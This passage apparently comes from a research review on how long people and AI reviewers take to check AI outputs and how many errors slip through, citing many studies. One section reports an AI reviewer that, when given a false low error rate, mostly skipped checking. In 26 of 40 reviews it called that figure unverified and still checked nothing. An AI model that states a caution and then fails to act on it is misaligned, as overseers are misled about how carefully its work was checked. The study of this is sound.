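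If an escaped error loses 20 hours instead of 10, the best checking time rises by only three and a half minutes, and the share of errors that escape halves. Making errors easier to find reduces both checking time and escapes. If k falls from 5 minutes to 2.5, the best checking time for a 10% error rate drops from 12.3 minutes to 7.9, and the escape rate drops from 0.85% to 0.42%.

Skipping review is safe only if the reviewer knows that the error rate is below q0. In the example, Lijo calculates that 352 drafts in a row would have to pass a full check before anyone could be 95% confident that it is.

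### Why over-trust looks faster

If the reviewer believes that 1% of drafts contain an error when 10% do, the formula gives a checking time of under a minute instead of 12. The reviewer then spends about 12 minutes less on each draft, counting the repairs no longer made. But 8.5% of drafts go out with an error instead of 0.85%, which adds 46 minutes per draft later. The net loss is about 33.5 minutes per draft.

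Someone else often spends those 46 minutes, so a reviewer who trusts the draft too much would look more productive in a time study that ends at approval.

If the reviewer underestimates the error rate by a factor of m and still checks a little, the net loss is k(m − 1 − ln m). Overestimating the rate tenfold causes a much smaller net loss, only seven minutes in this example.

### Where the formula fails

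Lijo proves that over-trust never leads to more checking or fewer escaped errors, whatever the shape of the detection curve, but the exact number of minutes depends on the curve being exponential. When he tried curves where the chance of finding the error rises or falls during the search, the best checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate, and the escape rate no longer stayed constant.

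The formula also assumes at most one error per draft, but long outputs often have several, like the failed agent runs that Qi and colleagues studied. If a draft contains five errors and the reviewer finds each independently at the same rate, there is a 36% chance that at least one remains after 12.3 minutes. If each missed error wastes ten hours, replacing q with the expected number of errors gives a best checking time of about 32 minutes.

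A third problem is that the reviewer may run out of material to check. The exponential curve describes a searcher who may look at the same place twice. If someone instead checks the nine figures in a short brief one by one, and recognises any error on sight, their detection curve rises in a straight line to 100%. Every minute of checking is then equally valuable, so it is best to check either everything or nothing.

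People also look straight at some errors without recognising them, and more time may not help with these. If a reviewer can recognise only 60% of errors, the curve levels off at 60%. With that limit, the best checking time in the example falls to 9.8 minutes, and 4.8% of drafts go out with an error.

An exponential curve that rises and then levels off fits human data from airport security reasonably well. In *Two-component model of security inspection*, Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger analysed how 416 screeners judged 40 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a bomb. Fitted to the times at which each screener correctly spotted bombs, the curve explained about 80% of the variation on average. This isn't a very strict test, since any running total of successes rises and then levels off. The screeners also searched each picture for only seconds, which is very different from reading a report.

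Trained screeners detected more bombs than untrained screeners and spotted them faster, in 5.7 seconds on average compared with 9.1. According to the model, they both searched and decided more quickly, so training may lower k as well as raise the level at which the curve flattens.

### A test with AI reviewers

In October 2026, Lijo tested some of these predictions on AI reviewers instead of people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed AI drafts of a brief with nine figures from three companies' filings. Some drafts contained one planted error. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and Lijo measured effort in lookups instead of minutes. The reviewer's instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. A full check of nine lookups therefore counted as 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

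When Lijo fixed the number of lookups at one, three or nine, the reviewer caught 32%, 48% and 100% of the planted errors. The reviewer picked suspicious lines, so the first lookup hit the wrong figure about twice as often as a random choice would have. An exponential curve fitted these results slightly better than a straight line, but each level had only 25 drafts.

In a second part, the reviewer knew the true error rate and chose how much to check. It checked more when errors were more common, but without the gradual increase that the formula predicts. In 96% of reviews it made either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three quarters of reviews, and from 10% upwards it checked everything in every review.

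In the third part, Lijo tested over-trust by telling the reviewer that the drafter's error rate was 3% when it was 30%. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews. Wrong figures reached the final brief in 22.5% of cases, compared with none when the reviewer knew the true rate. Under the stated time values, over-trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes later. Telling the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

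The results support the direction of the over-trust prediction for one model that had a price list in its instructions. That model corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that showed the error. People, however, rarely know the prices and can miss a wrong figure even when the right one is next to it.

### What people find when they take longer

In most of the evidence, people set their own pace, whereas an ideal experiment would assign reviewing times at random. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants judged whether pieces of content were true and whether AI had written them. Judgements that took longer than the median of 34 seconds were right about truth 74.1% of the time, compared with 67.3% for faster ones, and right about AI authorship 56.4% of the time, compared with 47.8%. The extra time may have helped, or slower participants may have been more careful or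 better informed.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people overseeing AI agents whose work sometimes contained defects that caused no visible failure. Participants who detected such a defect tended to spend longer on the task and pause more often without typing. Here, too, cause and effect are hard to separate, because someone who notices a defect then needs time to investigate it. Participants who missed a defect often reported high confidence, and seeing the outcomes of the previous round didn't correct this. Feeling confident is therefore not a reliable sign that a reviewer has checked enough.

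A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. When a task with a hidden defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24 defects (50%). When one correct task came in between, they resolved only 1 of 11 (9%). That is a large drop, although the samples are small.

The regressions by Kemerer and Paulk are still the best evidence that reviewers find more errors in code when they work more slowly. Khojah and colleagues also cite an eye-tracking study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs.

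It is less clear whether people adjust their checking time to the stakes. In *A test of economic models of stopping policy in visual search* (Drury and Chi, 1995), ten students inspected circuit boards under different fault rates and costs. The students searched systematically and stopped after one or two complete scans. When they looked for a single kind of fault, their stopping time depended only on which kind it was, not on how common or costly faults were. Drury and Chi still consider the students' strategy optimal under their economic model. If people check in complete passes, a moderate change in stakes may not justify another pass.

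Lijo cites a 2023 experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people did weigh the effort of checking against the stakes. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment that varied both the stakes and whether participants could get AI advice. Having something at stake raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points without the advice and about 7 with it, a difference that was not significant.

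### Rare errors and long sessions

As AI systems improve, reviewers will see fewer errors, and people miss a larger share of things that are rare. In the first experiment on this effect, by Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

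People in that experiment still missed fewer targets overall when targets were rarer, with 3.5 misses per hundred images at 50% prevalence and 0.3 at 1%. But misses became only about 12 times rarer, while targets became 50 times rarer. Lijo's formula also leads reviewers to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so missing a larger share isn't necessarily a mistake. It is a mistake when an escaped error would do so much harm that even rare errors deserve a full check.

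Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Shifts were larger in smaller studies, so the true average may be lower. They found no reliable change in people's ability to tell targets from other things. Professionals such as radiologists and security officers showed no reliable advantage over novices.

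The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find, which probably made people expect to find nothing in the next image. Reviewers of AI output seldom get such prompt feedback, so the laboratory figures may overstate the effect for them. The figures may also not carry over because reading a report differs from searching an image.

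One data-labelling experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) is somewhat closer to reviewing AI output. People missed more than half of the positive cases when these made up 10% of the items. Combining several people's judgements usually reduced misses, but not in this experiment. A majority vote can't help when most voters are likely to be wrong. If three people each independently miss 55% of errors, a majority vote misses 57%. If a single objection were enough to reject an output, they would miss only 17% but raise more false alarms.

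Several measures make people more alert to rare targets. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards reduce the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) mixed in extra images with known targets and told people afterwards whether they had found them. This reduced misses, but mainly for the kinds of target in the extra images. Similarly, planting wrong figures in AI reports might help reviewers spot other wrong figures but not missing arguments.

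Evidence on whether inspectors miss more in long sessions is mixed. In one study of industrial inspectors, detection fell over sessions of one or two hours, but trained, experienced people doing the same task in a laboratory showed no significant fall. Short breaks every 20 minutes helped in some conditions. This fits the code inspection records, where advice to stop after an hour or two is common but the evidence for a particular limit is weak.

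### Source passages and AI explanations

A good review aid shortens review by lowering k, so that reviewers find errors sooner, but a bad one may shorten it by persuading them to stop sooner without finding more. The only way to tell which has happened is to count the errors they missed.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured both the speed and the accuracy of checking. They recruited 162 members of the public to check facts and summaries that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw an AI-written explanation of the answer.

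| What people saw | Time per judgement | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 s | 74% | 91% |
| Three matching paragraphs | 33.0 s | 81% | 84% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 s | 41% | 98% |

The last two columns follow from the overall accuracy and acceptance rates that Irons and colleagues report. Overall accuracy was 86%, 83% and 81%, and the differences were not statistically significant. The explanations nearly halved checking time, but people who saw them accepted almost everything and missed well over half of the errors. Time and overall accuracy alone don't show this problem, because accepting an answer is usually the right decision when 70% of answers are correct.

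If the exponential curve holds and people missed errors only because they stopped too soon, these figures give a k of about 34 seconds with the full article, 20 with the paragraphs and 49 with the explanations. Errors were easier to find with the paragraphs than with the full article, and apparently harder to find with the explanations. These estimates are only illustrative, because the times cover only correct judgements and some people probably misread the evidence rather than stopping too soon.

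The explanations in this experiment were unusually misleading, because Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check the answer but had instructed that AI to justify it. A more neutral explanation might do less harm. People with the full text were the most accurate on lists and summaries, which require evidence from several parts of an article, but their lead over the group with paragraphs was not significant.

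Explanations don't always save time. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants who saw the most persuasive explanations took much longer to decide than those who saw only the AI's prediction. Explanations made people rely more on wrong predictions and did not make their decisions more accurate.

Uncertainty ratings can direct checking to where errors are more likely. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw a rating for the whole answer reported searching the internet in 51% of cases where the AI was wrong and 40% where it was right. People who saw ratings for the individual relations within an answer made about twice as many web searches when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Those who saw no ratings, or ratings for single tokens, checked right and wrong answers about equally often.

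### Smaller units and partial checks

*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) tested ways to make long summaries easier to check. The summaries were about 200 words long and covered science fiction stories averaging about 5,200 words and biomedical articles averaging about 3,100. People either rated a whole summary for accuracy or judged whether the source supported short units of it, often single clauses. With the second method, the summary's score was the share of judged units that were supported.

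Smaller units made people agree more. For the stories, the standard deviation of people's scores for the same summary fell from 18.5 points out of 100 to 6.8. Across all the material, it fell from 14.0 to 7.8.

Judging every unit apparently improves agreement and shows where each error is, but it probably takes longer. At roughly ten words per unit, a 227-word summary has about 23 units, and judging them all at the median of 41 seconds each takes about 16 minutes. For whole-summary ratings of biomedical articles, the instructions suggested 15 minutes to read the source, then five minutes for each of three summaries.

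Checking only half of the units, chosen at random, saves much of that time. The scores ranked summaries much as the full check did, with rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.89, though the spread between people's scores grew by 30% to 40%. A partial check therefore works for comparing summaries or estimating their accuracy, but on average it leaves half of the errors in units that nobody checks. Krishna and colleagues also point out that it may miss the problems in summaries with very few errors.

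They then tested whether highlighting relevant sentences in the source saves time. The best software they tried placed the right sentence among its top three suggestions 61% of the time. For comparison, they also marked the right sentences by hand.

| Highlights | Correct judgements | Median time per unit | Median time, first five units |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 41.4 s | 115.6 s |
| Chosen by software | 92% | 48.2 s | 84.6 s |
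| Chosen by hand | 92% | 40.4 s | 60.4 s |

Highlights saved time at the beginning but hardly any overall, and those chosen by software made people slightly slower. After the first fifth of a summary, people knew the source well enough to find the evidence themselves. Most said they had to read the whole document anyway. A wrong highlight wastes time, and no highlight can show that a claim lacks support, so the reviewer still has to search the rest of the text.

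Matching paragraphs saved people time in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, but each person checked only five answers per article. Links to sources may therefore help most when someone checks a few claims from a long document, and least when someone checks every claim.

### AI-written comments on code

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which 29 developers reviewed small programs with planted faults, an average of four per program. They reviewed some programs without help. For others, they started from either a review written by GPT-4 or a complete list of the planted faults, which the researchers presented as an AI review. The researchers analysed 24 reviews of each kind.

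| Starting point | Mean time | Median time | Planted faults in the final review (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 42 min | 37 min | 50% |
| GPT-4's review | 56 min | 42 min | 50% |
| Complete list of planted faults | 57 min | 50 min | 100% |

Neither aid saved time. The differences were not statistically significant, and with so few reviews the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Developers had to read each comment, understand it and check it against the code, which takes time even when every comment is right. Reviewers at Meta also spent longer on a change when Maddila and colleagues showed them AI-written fixes. Developers still used their time more productively with the complete list of faults. At four faults per program, they spent roughly 14 minutes per planted fault with the list and 21 without help.

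GPT-4's reviews included 42% of the planted faults on average. Developers kept most of its comments but added few of the planted faults it had missed, and their final reviews contained no more planted faults than reviews done without help. The final reviews listed more problems in total (11.8 on average, compared with 7.7), but two outside developers rated GPT-4's additional problems as less serious than the planted ones. Developers were about equally confident in their reviews in all three conditions.

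Starting from GPT-4's reviews also narrowed what developers looked at. They commented on 371 different lines of code across all of those reviews, compared with 484 across all reviews done without help. Having a model suggest which parts of an agent's trace to read carries the same risk. The paper recommends that developers look at an AI review only after finishing their own, which won't save time but may reveal faults they missed.

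GPT-4 missed more than half of the planted faults, and newer systems miss far fewer. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), AI reviewers accepted 1.0% of faulty programs when they gave only a verdict, and 0.8% when they also explained it and proposed a fix. However, they rejected 14% of correct programs when they added an explanation to the verdict, and 16% when they also proposed a fix.

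Suppose 10 of 100 programs are faulty. An AI reviewer that explains its verdict and proposes a fix would reject nearly all 10, along with about 14 correct ones. Only about 0.1% of the programs it accepts would be faulty, well below the 0.85% at which checking stops being worthwhile in Lijo's example, so a person could check only the 24 rejected programs. Because four in ten of these are faulty, the formula gives about 19 minutes each, or eight hours in total. Checking all 100 programs for 12 minutes each would take almost 21 hours.

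This saving depends on the AI reviewer being as accurate on real changes as on planted bugs. An AI reviewer might tend to overlook the mistakes another AI system makes, which would make the accepted programs less safe than they appear. The estimate also uses the same k for people as before. Explanations that point to the fault should lower k for faulty programs, but a convincing explanation of a nonexistent fault could take a long time to rule out. The paper did not time people using these reviews, but it suggests a study to compare the minutes saved with the minutes spent on false alarms.

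## How review time grows with length and difficulty

Suppose a colleague takes 20 minutes to review a 500-line change that took six hours to write. There are three simple hypotheses about how long other changes should take to review.

Three models could describe review time. In the first, it is proportional to length, which means a length elasticity (b) of 1. In the second, it is a roughly fixed share of completion time, here about 6%. In the third, reviewers have a fixed amount of time, set by what they are willing, allowed or paid to spend, so b is 0 and they read longer outputs less thoroughly.

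| Change | Proportional to length | Fixed share of completion time | Fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 lines, 12 hours of work | 200 min | 40 min | 20 min |
| 5,000 lines, 60 hours of work | 200 min | 200 min | 20 min |
| 500 lines, 60 hours of work | 20 min | 200 min | 20 min |

If completion time grows in proportion to length, as in the middle row, review times alone can't distinguish the first two hypotheses.

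A reviewer may also combine these approaches, for example by reading at a steady pace until the time budget runs out. A value of b between 0 and 1 could therefore come from a budget, or from a fixed start-up time followed by steady reading. As outputs get longer, b falls towards zero under a budget but rises with a fixed start-up time. With five minutes of start-up and three seconds a line, for example, b is 0.66 between 100 and 400 lines and 0.88 between 400 and 1,600.

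### The measured times side by side

The table gives the minutes for one item, or person-minutes if several people worked on the same item.

| Study and output | Length | Judges | What they did | Minutes | How timed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna, Roy and Iyyer: two answers | about 370 words | volunteers, mostly students | chose the better | 2 | self-report |
| Fan and colleagues: two answers and a reference | about 790 words | people who had studied the subject | compared point by point | 7 | not stated |
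| Malaviya and colleagues: one answer | about 114 words | experts | rated and corrected every sentence | 13.8 | not stated |
| Xu and colleagues: two answers | varied | hired experts | chose the better and wrote reasons | 15–30 | self-report |
| *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*: three reports | full reports | five experts | ranked them, without or with detailed checks | 45–50 or 90 | reported average |
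| Bai and colleagues: one or more documents | 15,000–129,000 words | experts | answered one question | 6–13 (medians) | platform log |
| Kerzendorf and colleagues: telescope proposal | one proposal | astronomers | scored it and commented | 30–45 (median) | questionnaire |
| Egelman and colleagues: code change | all sizes | colleagues at Google | approved it or asked for changes | 4 (median) | activity logs |
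| METR: fix for one issue | small | maintainers or contractors | scored it | 3.5 or 8 | reported average |
| *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*: program | small | developers | looked for faults unaided | 42 | reported average |
| Porter and colleagues: code | about 300 lines | one to four reviewers | prepared and met | about 400 | reported median |
| Laitenberger and colleagues: code | median 1,450 lines | usually three reviewers | prepared and met | 480 (median) | hours entered in a database |
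| Badave and colleagues: agent run | 4 steps in the printed example | reviewers | looked for a hallucination | 8–12 | reported range |
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues: agent run | median 10 steps | three experts | named the step that caused the failure | 27.5 | total hours divided by runs |
| Deshpande and colleagues: GAIA run | mean 8.3 spans | people with debugging experience | listed every error | 30 | reported average |
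| The same: SWE-bench run | mean 32.6 spans | the same | the same | 40 | reported average |
| Patwardhan and colleagues: work products | 404 minutes of work | experts in the occupation | compared two or more | 109 | monitoring software |
| *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction*: spreadsheet | one trial protocol | trial coordinators | checked and corrected every entry | 90 (median) | reported median |

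Fitting a line through these rows would be a mistake, because instructions, expertise and pay change from row to row along with length. Krishna's volunteers took two minutes for 370 words, while Malaviya's experts took almost 14 minutes for 114. Those two rows give b ≈ −1.6, which would mean that doubling the length of a text cuts review time by two thirds. Replacing Malaviya's experts with Fan's judges gives b ≈ 1.7.

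Adding more studies wouldn't necessarily show how review time grows with length, because the most careful protocols tend to be used on the shortest texts. Researchers choose the length of the material with the instructions in mind, and checking every sentence is practical only when there are few. Comparisons are much more reliable when the same kind of people follow the same instructions on items of different lengths.

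### Equations from text labelling

Researchers in active learning have fitted equations of this kind. In active learning, software chooses which examples a person labels next, so that a model can learn from fewer examples. Whether this saves work depends on how long each example takes to label.

Ringger, Carmen and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the Costs of Machine-Assisted Corpus Annotation through a User Study*, had people of various skill levels correct labels that software had proposed. This is a miniature version of reviewing AI output. The labels were parts of speech, such as noun or verb. Haertel, Ringger and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the Costs of Sampling Methods in Active Learning for Annotation*, give the resulting equation:

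T = 3.795L + 5.387c + 12.57

T is the time for a sentence in seconds, L is its length in tokens, and c is the number of words whose label needs correcting. For a sentence of 25 tokens with two wrong labels, the equation gives 118 seconds: about 95 for going through the words, 11 for the corrections, and the rest for start-up. Doubling both the tokens and the wrong labels gives 224 seconds, so b is 0.92.

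Reviewers spend most of their time looking at words, whether or not the labels are wrong. If the software's error rate falls from 10% to 3%, the predicted time for a 25-token sentence falls by only 8%. So someone who has to check every item saves little time when the AI gets better.

The equation nevertheless predicts individual times poorly. Length and corrections together explain only 18% of the variation, and the standard error is 89.5, presumably in seconds, which is three quarters of the predicted time for the example sentence. Some of the unexplained variation probably comes from differences in skill, which the equation leaves out. Review time can therefore be almost proportional to length on average even though length is a poor predictor of how long a particular review will take.

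Which method of choosing sentences looked best also depended on how the work was counted. Haertel and colleagues found that always picking the longest sentences did rather well if each sentence counted as the same amount of work, but worse than picking at random if each word did. Budgeting reviews per document has the same problem. It underestimates the work of reviewing long documents because it doesn't count the extra reading.

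Tomanek and Hahn, in *Annotation Time Stamps*, timed two linguistics students as they marked the names of people, places and organisations in newspaper articles about plane crashes. The students first labelled 15,203 separate noun phrases, averaging 3.0 tokens, and later all 3,113 sentences in the same articles, averaging 24.7 tokens. They used keyboard shortcuts so that the times would reflect decisions rather than mouse movements.

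In one block of 500 phrases, a student averaged 1.37 seconds per phrase. Sentences took roughly 4.5 to 6 seconds each, depending on the block. This gives b between 0.56 and 0.70. But about 40% of the words in the sentences were outside the noun phrases, and names hardly ever occur there. If length counts only the words inside noun phrases, b rises to between 0.75 and 0.93. Time was closer to proportional to the number of words that might be names than to the total number of words.

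The students took about five seconds to label the names in a sentence of about 25 tokens. An average reader needs slightly longer than that to read 25 words, so the students were evidently scanning for names. The part-of-speech equation gives about two minutes for a sentence of the same length, so the time per word can differ more than twentyfold between two tasks that are both called labelling.

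Individual phrases took between 0.54 and 10.2 seconds within a single block. In later regressions on each student's phrase times, simple features such as word count, character count and capital letters explained about 47% of the variation. Adding measures of linguistic complexity and of links to the rest of the article raised this to about 62%. Both figures are much higher than 18%, probably in part because each regression covered only one person.

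### Elasticities for documents, code and agent runs

For professional reviews, the best data on length come from the Lucent site in Nuremberg. Laitenberger and colleagues report the link between size and preparation time in standard deviations, so converting it to b requires assumptions about the spread of both. Review teams usually spent a total of two to eight hours preparing. Most code was under 3,420 lines, and most documents were under 50 pages. If "usually" means the middle half of reviews and "most" means three quarters, b is about 0.16 for specifications, 0.43 for designs and 0.23 for code. Doubling the length of the code would then add about 17% to preparation time.

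These estimates may be somewhat low, because lines and pages only roughly measure how much there is to check, and this measurement error pulls b towards zero. Long files may also contain more repetitive code, which a reviewer can reasonably read faster.

Laitenberger and colleagues also report that preparation time levels off for larger items, as we would expect if reviewers had a limited time budget. They attribute this to fatigue, since they knew the review process well and doubted that the site was capping the number of reviewers. But elsewhere in the paper they mention deadlines as a natural limit on preparation, and their data don't show whether fatigue or lack of time caused the leveling off.

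According to Conley, however, the Cisco study found no relation between the size of a change and the number of lines reviewed per hour, which would put b near 1.

Deshpande and colleagues used the same instructions for reviewing GAIA and SWE-bench agent runs. The SWE-bench runs had almost four times as many spans and took 40 minutes to review, compared with 30 for the GAIA runs. If review time grows as length to the power b, then b is 0.21 when length is measured in spans and 0.38 when it is measured in raw log tokens.

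A start-up time can't easily explain such a low b, because to fit both averages, annotators would need almost 27 minutes before the first span and then only 25 seconds per span. Annotators found fewer errors per span in the SWE-bench runs (0.25 compared with 0.59), which could be because the spans were easier or because they read them less carefully.

Review time was more closely related to how much the annotators wrote. Their finished annotations averaged about 1,110 tokens for GAIA and 1,710 for SWE-bench, which gives b ≈ 0.67. Annotators also earned the same flat fee for either kind of run, so they had no financial reason to spend longer on the long ones.

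| What people did | Length | Time | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected word labels, by Haertel's equation | 25 → 50 tokens | 118 → 224 s | 0.92 |
| Marked names | 3.0 → 24.7 tokens | 1.4 → 4.5–6 s | 0.56–0.70 |
| Prepared for design reviews | pages | person-hours | about 0.4 |
| Prepared for specification or code reviews | pages or lines | person-hours | about 0.2 |
| Listed the errors in an agent run | 8.3 → 32.6 spans | 30 → 40 min | 0.21 |
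| Checked another person's list | 8.3 → 32.6 spans | 20 → 20 min | 0 |
| Answered a question about one document | 15,000 → 72,000 words | 13.1 → 8.5 min | −0.28 |

The zero may arise only because Deshpande and colleagues gave one round figure for both kinds of run. The negative value comes from comparing legal documents with novels in Bai and colleagues' data, so the type of text changed along with the length.

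b is generally highest where people had to decide on every small unit, and lowest where they could choose how closely to look. Short items also have the high values, as expected if people read steadily until their time runs out. But no single study in the table covers the whole range from a sentence to a long document, so this pattern has the same weakness as a line across the larger table.

Planting errors at the same density in short and long outputs would help show whether a low b means that reviewers read long outputs less carefully. They did if they find a smaller share of the errors in the long outputs, but if the share is the same in both, the long outputs were quicker to check per line.

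### Difficulty that length misses

An eye-tracking experiment on marking names shows that harder phrases can take more time to label without being much longer. Twenty people labelled 80 phrases, which had complex grammar, rare words, both or neither. The table covers the ten people who could see the whole article around each phrase. A fixation is a moment when the eye rests on one spot.

| Phrase | Time | Fixations on the phrase | Fixations on the surrounding text |
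|---|---|---|---|
| common words, simple structure | 4.0 s | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| rare words, simple structure | 9.2 s | 8.1 | 5.6 |
| common words, complex structure | 9.6 s | 18.1 | 1.5 |
| rare words, complex structure | 14.2 s | 25.4 | 5.0 |

People kept their eyes on the phrase when its structure was complex, but looked elsewhere in the article when it contained rare words, for example to find out whether "Roselawn" in "Roselawn accident" was a place. Complex structure and rare words both more than doubled the time. The phrase's word count wouldn't reflect the search through the article, just as the line count of a code change doesn't reflect the other files a reviewer has to open.

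The other ten people saw only the sentence containing the phrase. They took about as long and made as many errors, apparently because they spent the time thinking instead of searching the surrounding text.

Tomanek and Hahn's data show how difficulty affects labelling time for ordinary sentences. They simulated active learning, in which software picks the sentences it is least sure about for people to label. Reaching the same accuracy as with random sentences took 46% fewer tokens but only 33% less labelling time, so the selected sentences took about 24% more time per token. If an AI system refers only its uncertain passages to a person, the percentage saving in review time will probably be smaller than the percentage saving in words.

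Both students were also slower and less accurate on the same blocks of text. So the difficulty came at least partly from the text, and the extra seconds didn't fully make up for it.

Dao and colleagues tested whether features other than size predict which AI-written code changes get heavy discussion among changes of similar size. They ranked changes of 124 to 324 lines and checked how many of the top fifth were among the most discussed. The share was 33% when they ranked by size alone and 50% when they also used features such as file types and whether the description contained a plan. The improvement shows that size doesn't capture everything that matters to reviewers, though the study counted comments and reviews rather than minutes.

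Reviewers who lack expertise seem to take longer over the whole review. In METR's repository experiment and in the telescope reviews, outsiders tended to take longer than insiders on material of similar length.

Rebuilding context takes time mainly at the start of a task, as it seemed to for the contractors who wrote fixes for METR. If something similar happens in review, a short change in unfamiliar code would take the most minutes per line. The order of reviews would also matter, because a reviewer who has just seen one change already has most of the context for a second change to the same files.

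Distant dependencies are the one kind of difficulty that should push b above 1. Suppose each section of a report takes two minutes to read, and each pair of sections takes ten seconds to compare for contradictions. Doubling the report from ten sections to twenty then raises the review time from 27.5 minutes to almost 72, so b is about 1.4. No elasticity measured within a single study is that high. Either the material needed few such comparisons or, more likely for the agent runs and the long documents, reviewers skipped most of them.

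A reference answer probably removes some of the difficulty, as it seemed to for Fan's judges. Without one, the reviewer first has to work out what a good answer would contain, and how long that takes depends more on the question than on the length of the answer.

### Testing the fixed share

Testing the second hypothesis requires both a review time and a completion time for each of many tasks of different sizes. GDPval would be ideal, since its 220 public tasks take from half an hour to 100 hours to complete. Patwardhan and colleagues write their formula with a separate review time for each task, so OpenAI presumably has those times. But the paper gives only the average, 109 minutes, and the public release it describes consists of prompts and reference files. Zeinali and colleagues plan to publish expert completion times for the same tasks, but the individual review times would still be missing.

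We can still work out what the plot would look like under each hypothesis. The average review time is 19% of the mean task length, which the paper's table gives as 9.49 hours.

| Task | Work time | Review at a fixed 19% | Review on a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| shortest | 0.5 h | 6 min | 109 min |
| lower quartile | 2.4 h | 27 min | 109 min |
| median | 5 h | 57 min | 109 min |
| upper quartile | 10 h | 1 h 55 min | 109 min |
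| longest | 100 h | 19 h | 109 min |

Both columns are implausible at the extremes. Few graders would spend 19 hours comparing products, or 109 minutes on something that took half an hour to make. Actual review time probably rises with the size of the task, but less than proportionally.

Models also won less often on longer GDPval tasks. Reviewers of long tasks therefore see more weak drafts, which could raise review time, or lower it if the drafts have obvious faults and are quick to reject.

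Evidence from METR's repository experiment is mixed. Solutions to easier issues took less time to score, so completion time helps somewhat to predict review time, but review time as a share of completion time depended heavily on who did the work and who reviewed it. A better test would use the 296 AI-written changes for which METR's maintainers reported both times.

### Which hypothesis fits which output

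Proportional growth fits best when the instructions require a decision on every unit. Labelling words is the clearest case. Malaviya's sentence-by-sentence protocol and checking every entry in a clinical trial spreadsheet should behave in much the same way. Filling in the spreadsheet by hand also takes longer when it has more entries, so treating review time as a fixed share of that time would fit about as well. For this kind of checking, it is better to plan by the number of claims or entries than by the number of words.

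The available times don't show which hypothesis is right for ranking whole reports, because nobody compared short reports with long ones under the same instructions. But more detailed instructions nearly doubled the time experts spent on the same number of reports.

Reviewers seem most likely to work within a fixed amount of time when they search a long document for one answer. In the study by Bai and colleagues, experts earned a flat fee and could give up after 15 minutes, and their median times depended little on document length.

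Review times for agent runs also fit a time budget better than proportional growth, at least when annotators earn a flat fee per run. This evidence is weak because it comes from two averages for two kinds of task. None of the studies in the large table varied pay while keeping the output the same, which would directly test how much the budget depends on pay.

Code review time falls somewhere between staying fixed and growing in proportion to the length of the change. It is close to fixed in the Nuremberg data and apparently close to proportional in the Cisco data. If the Nuremberg estimate for code holds over a wider range, a change ten times as long gets only 1.7 times as much preparation time, and the time per line falls by 83%. A team that wants the same care for every line therefore has to set aside the extra hours in advance, because reviewers may not take them on their own.
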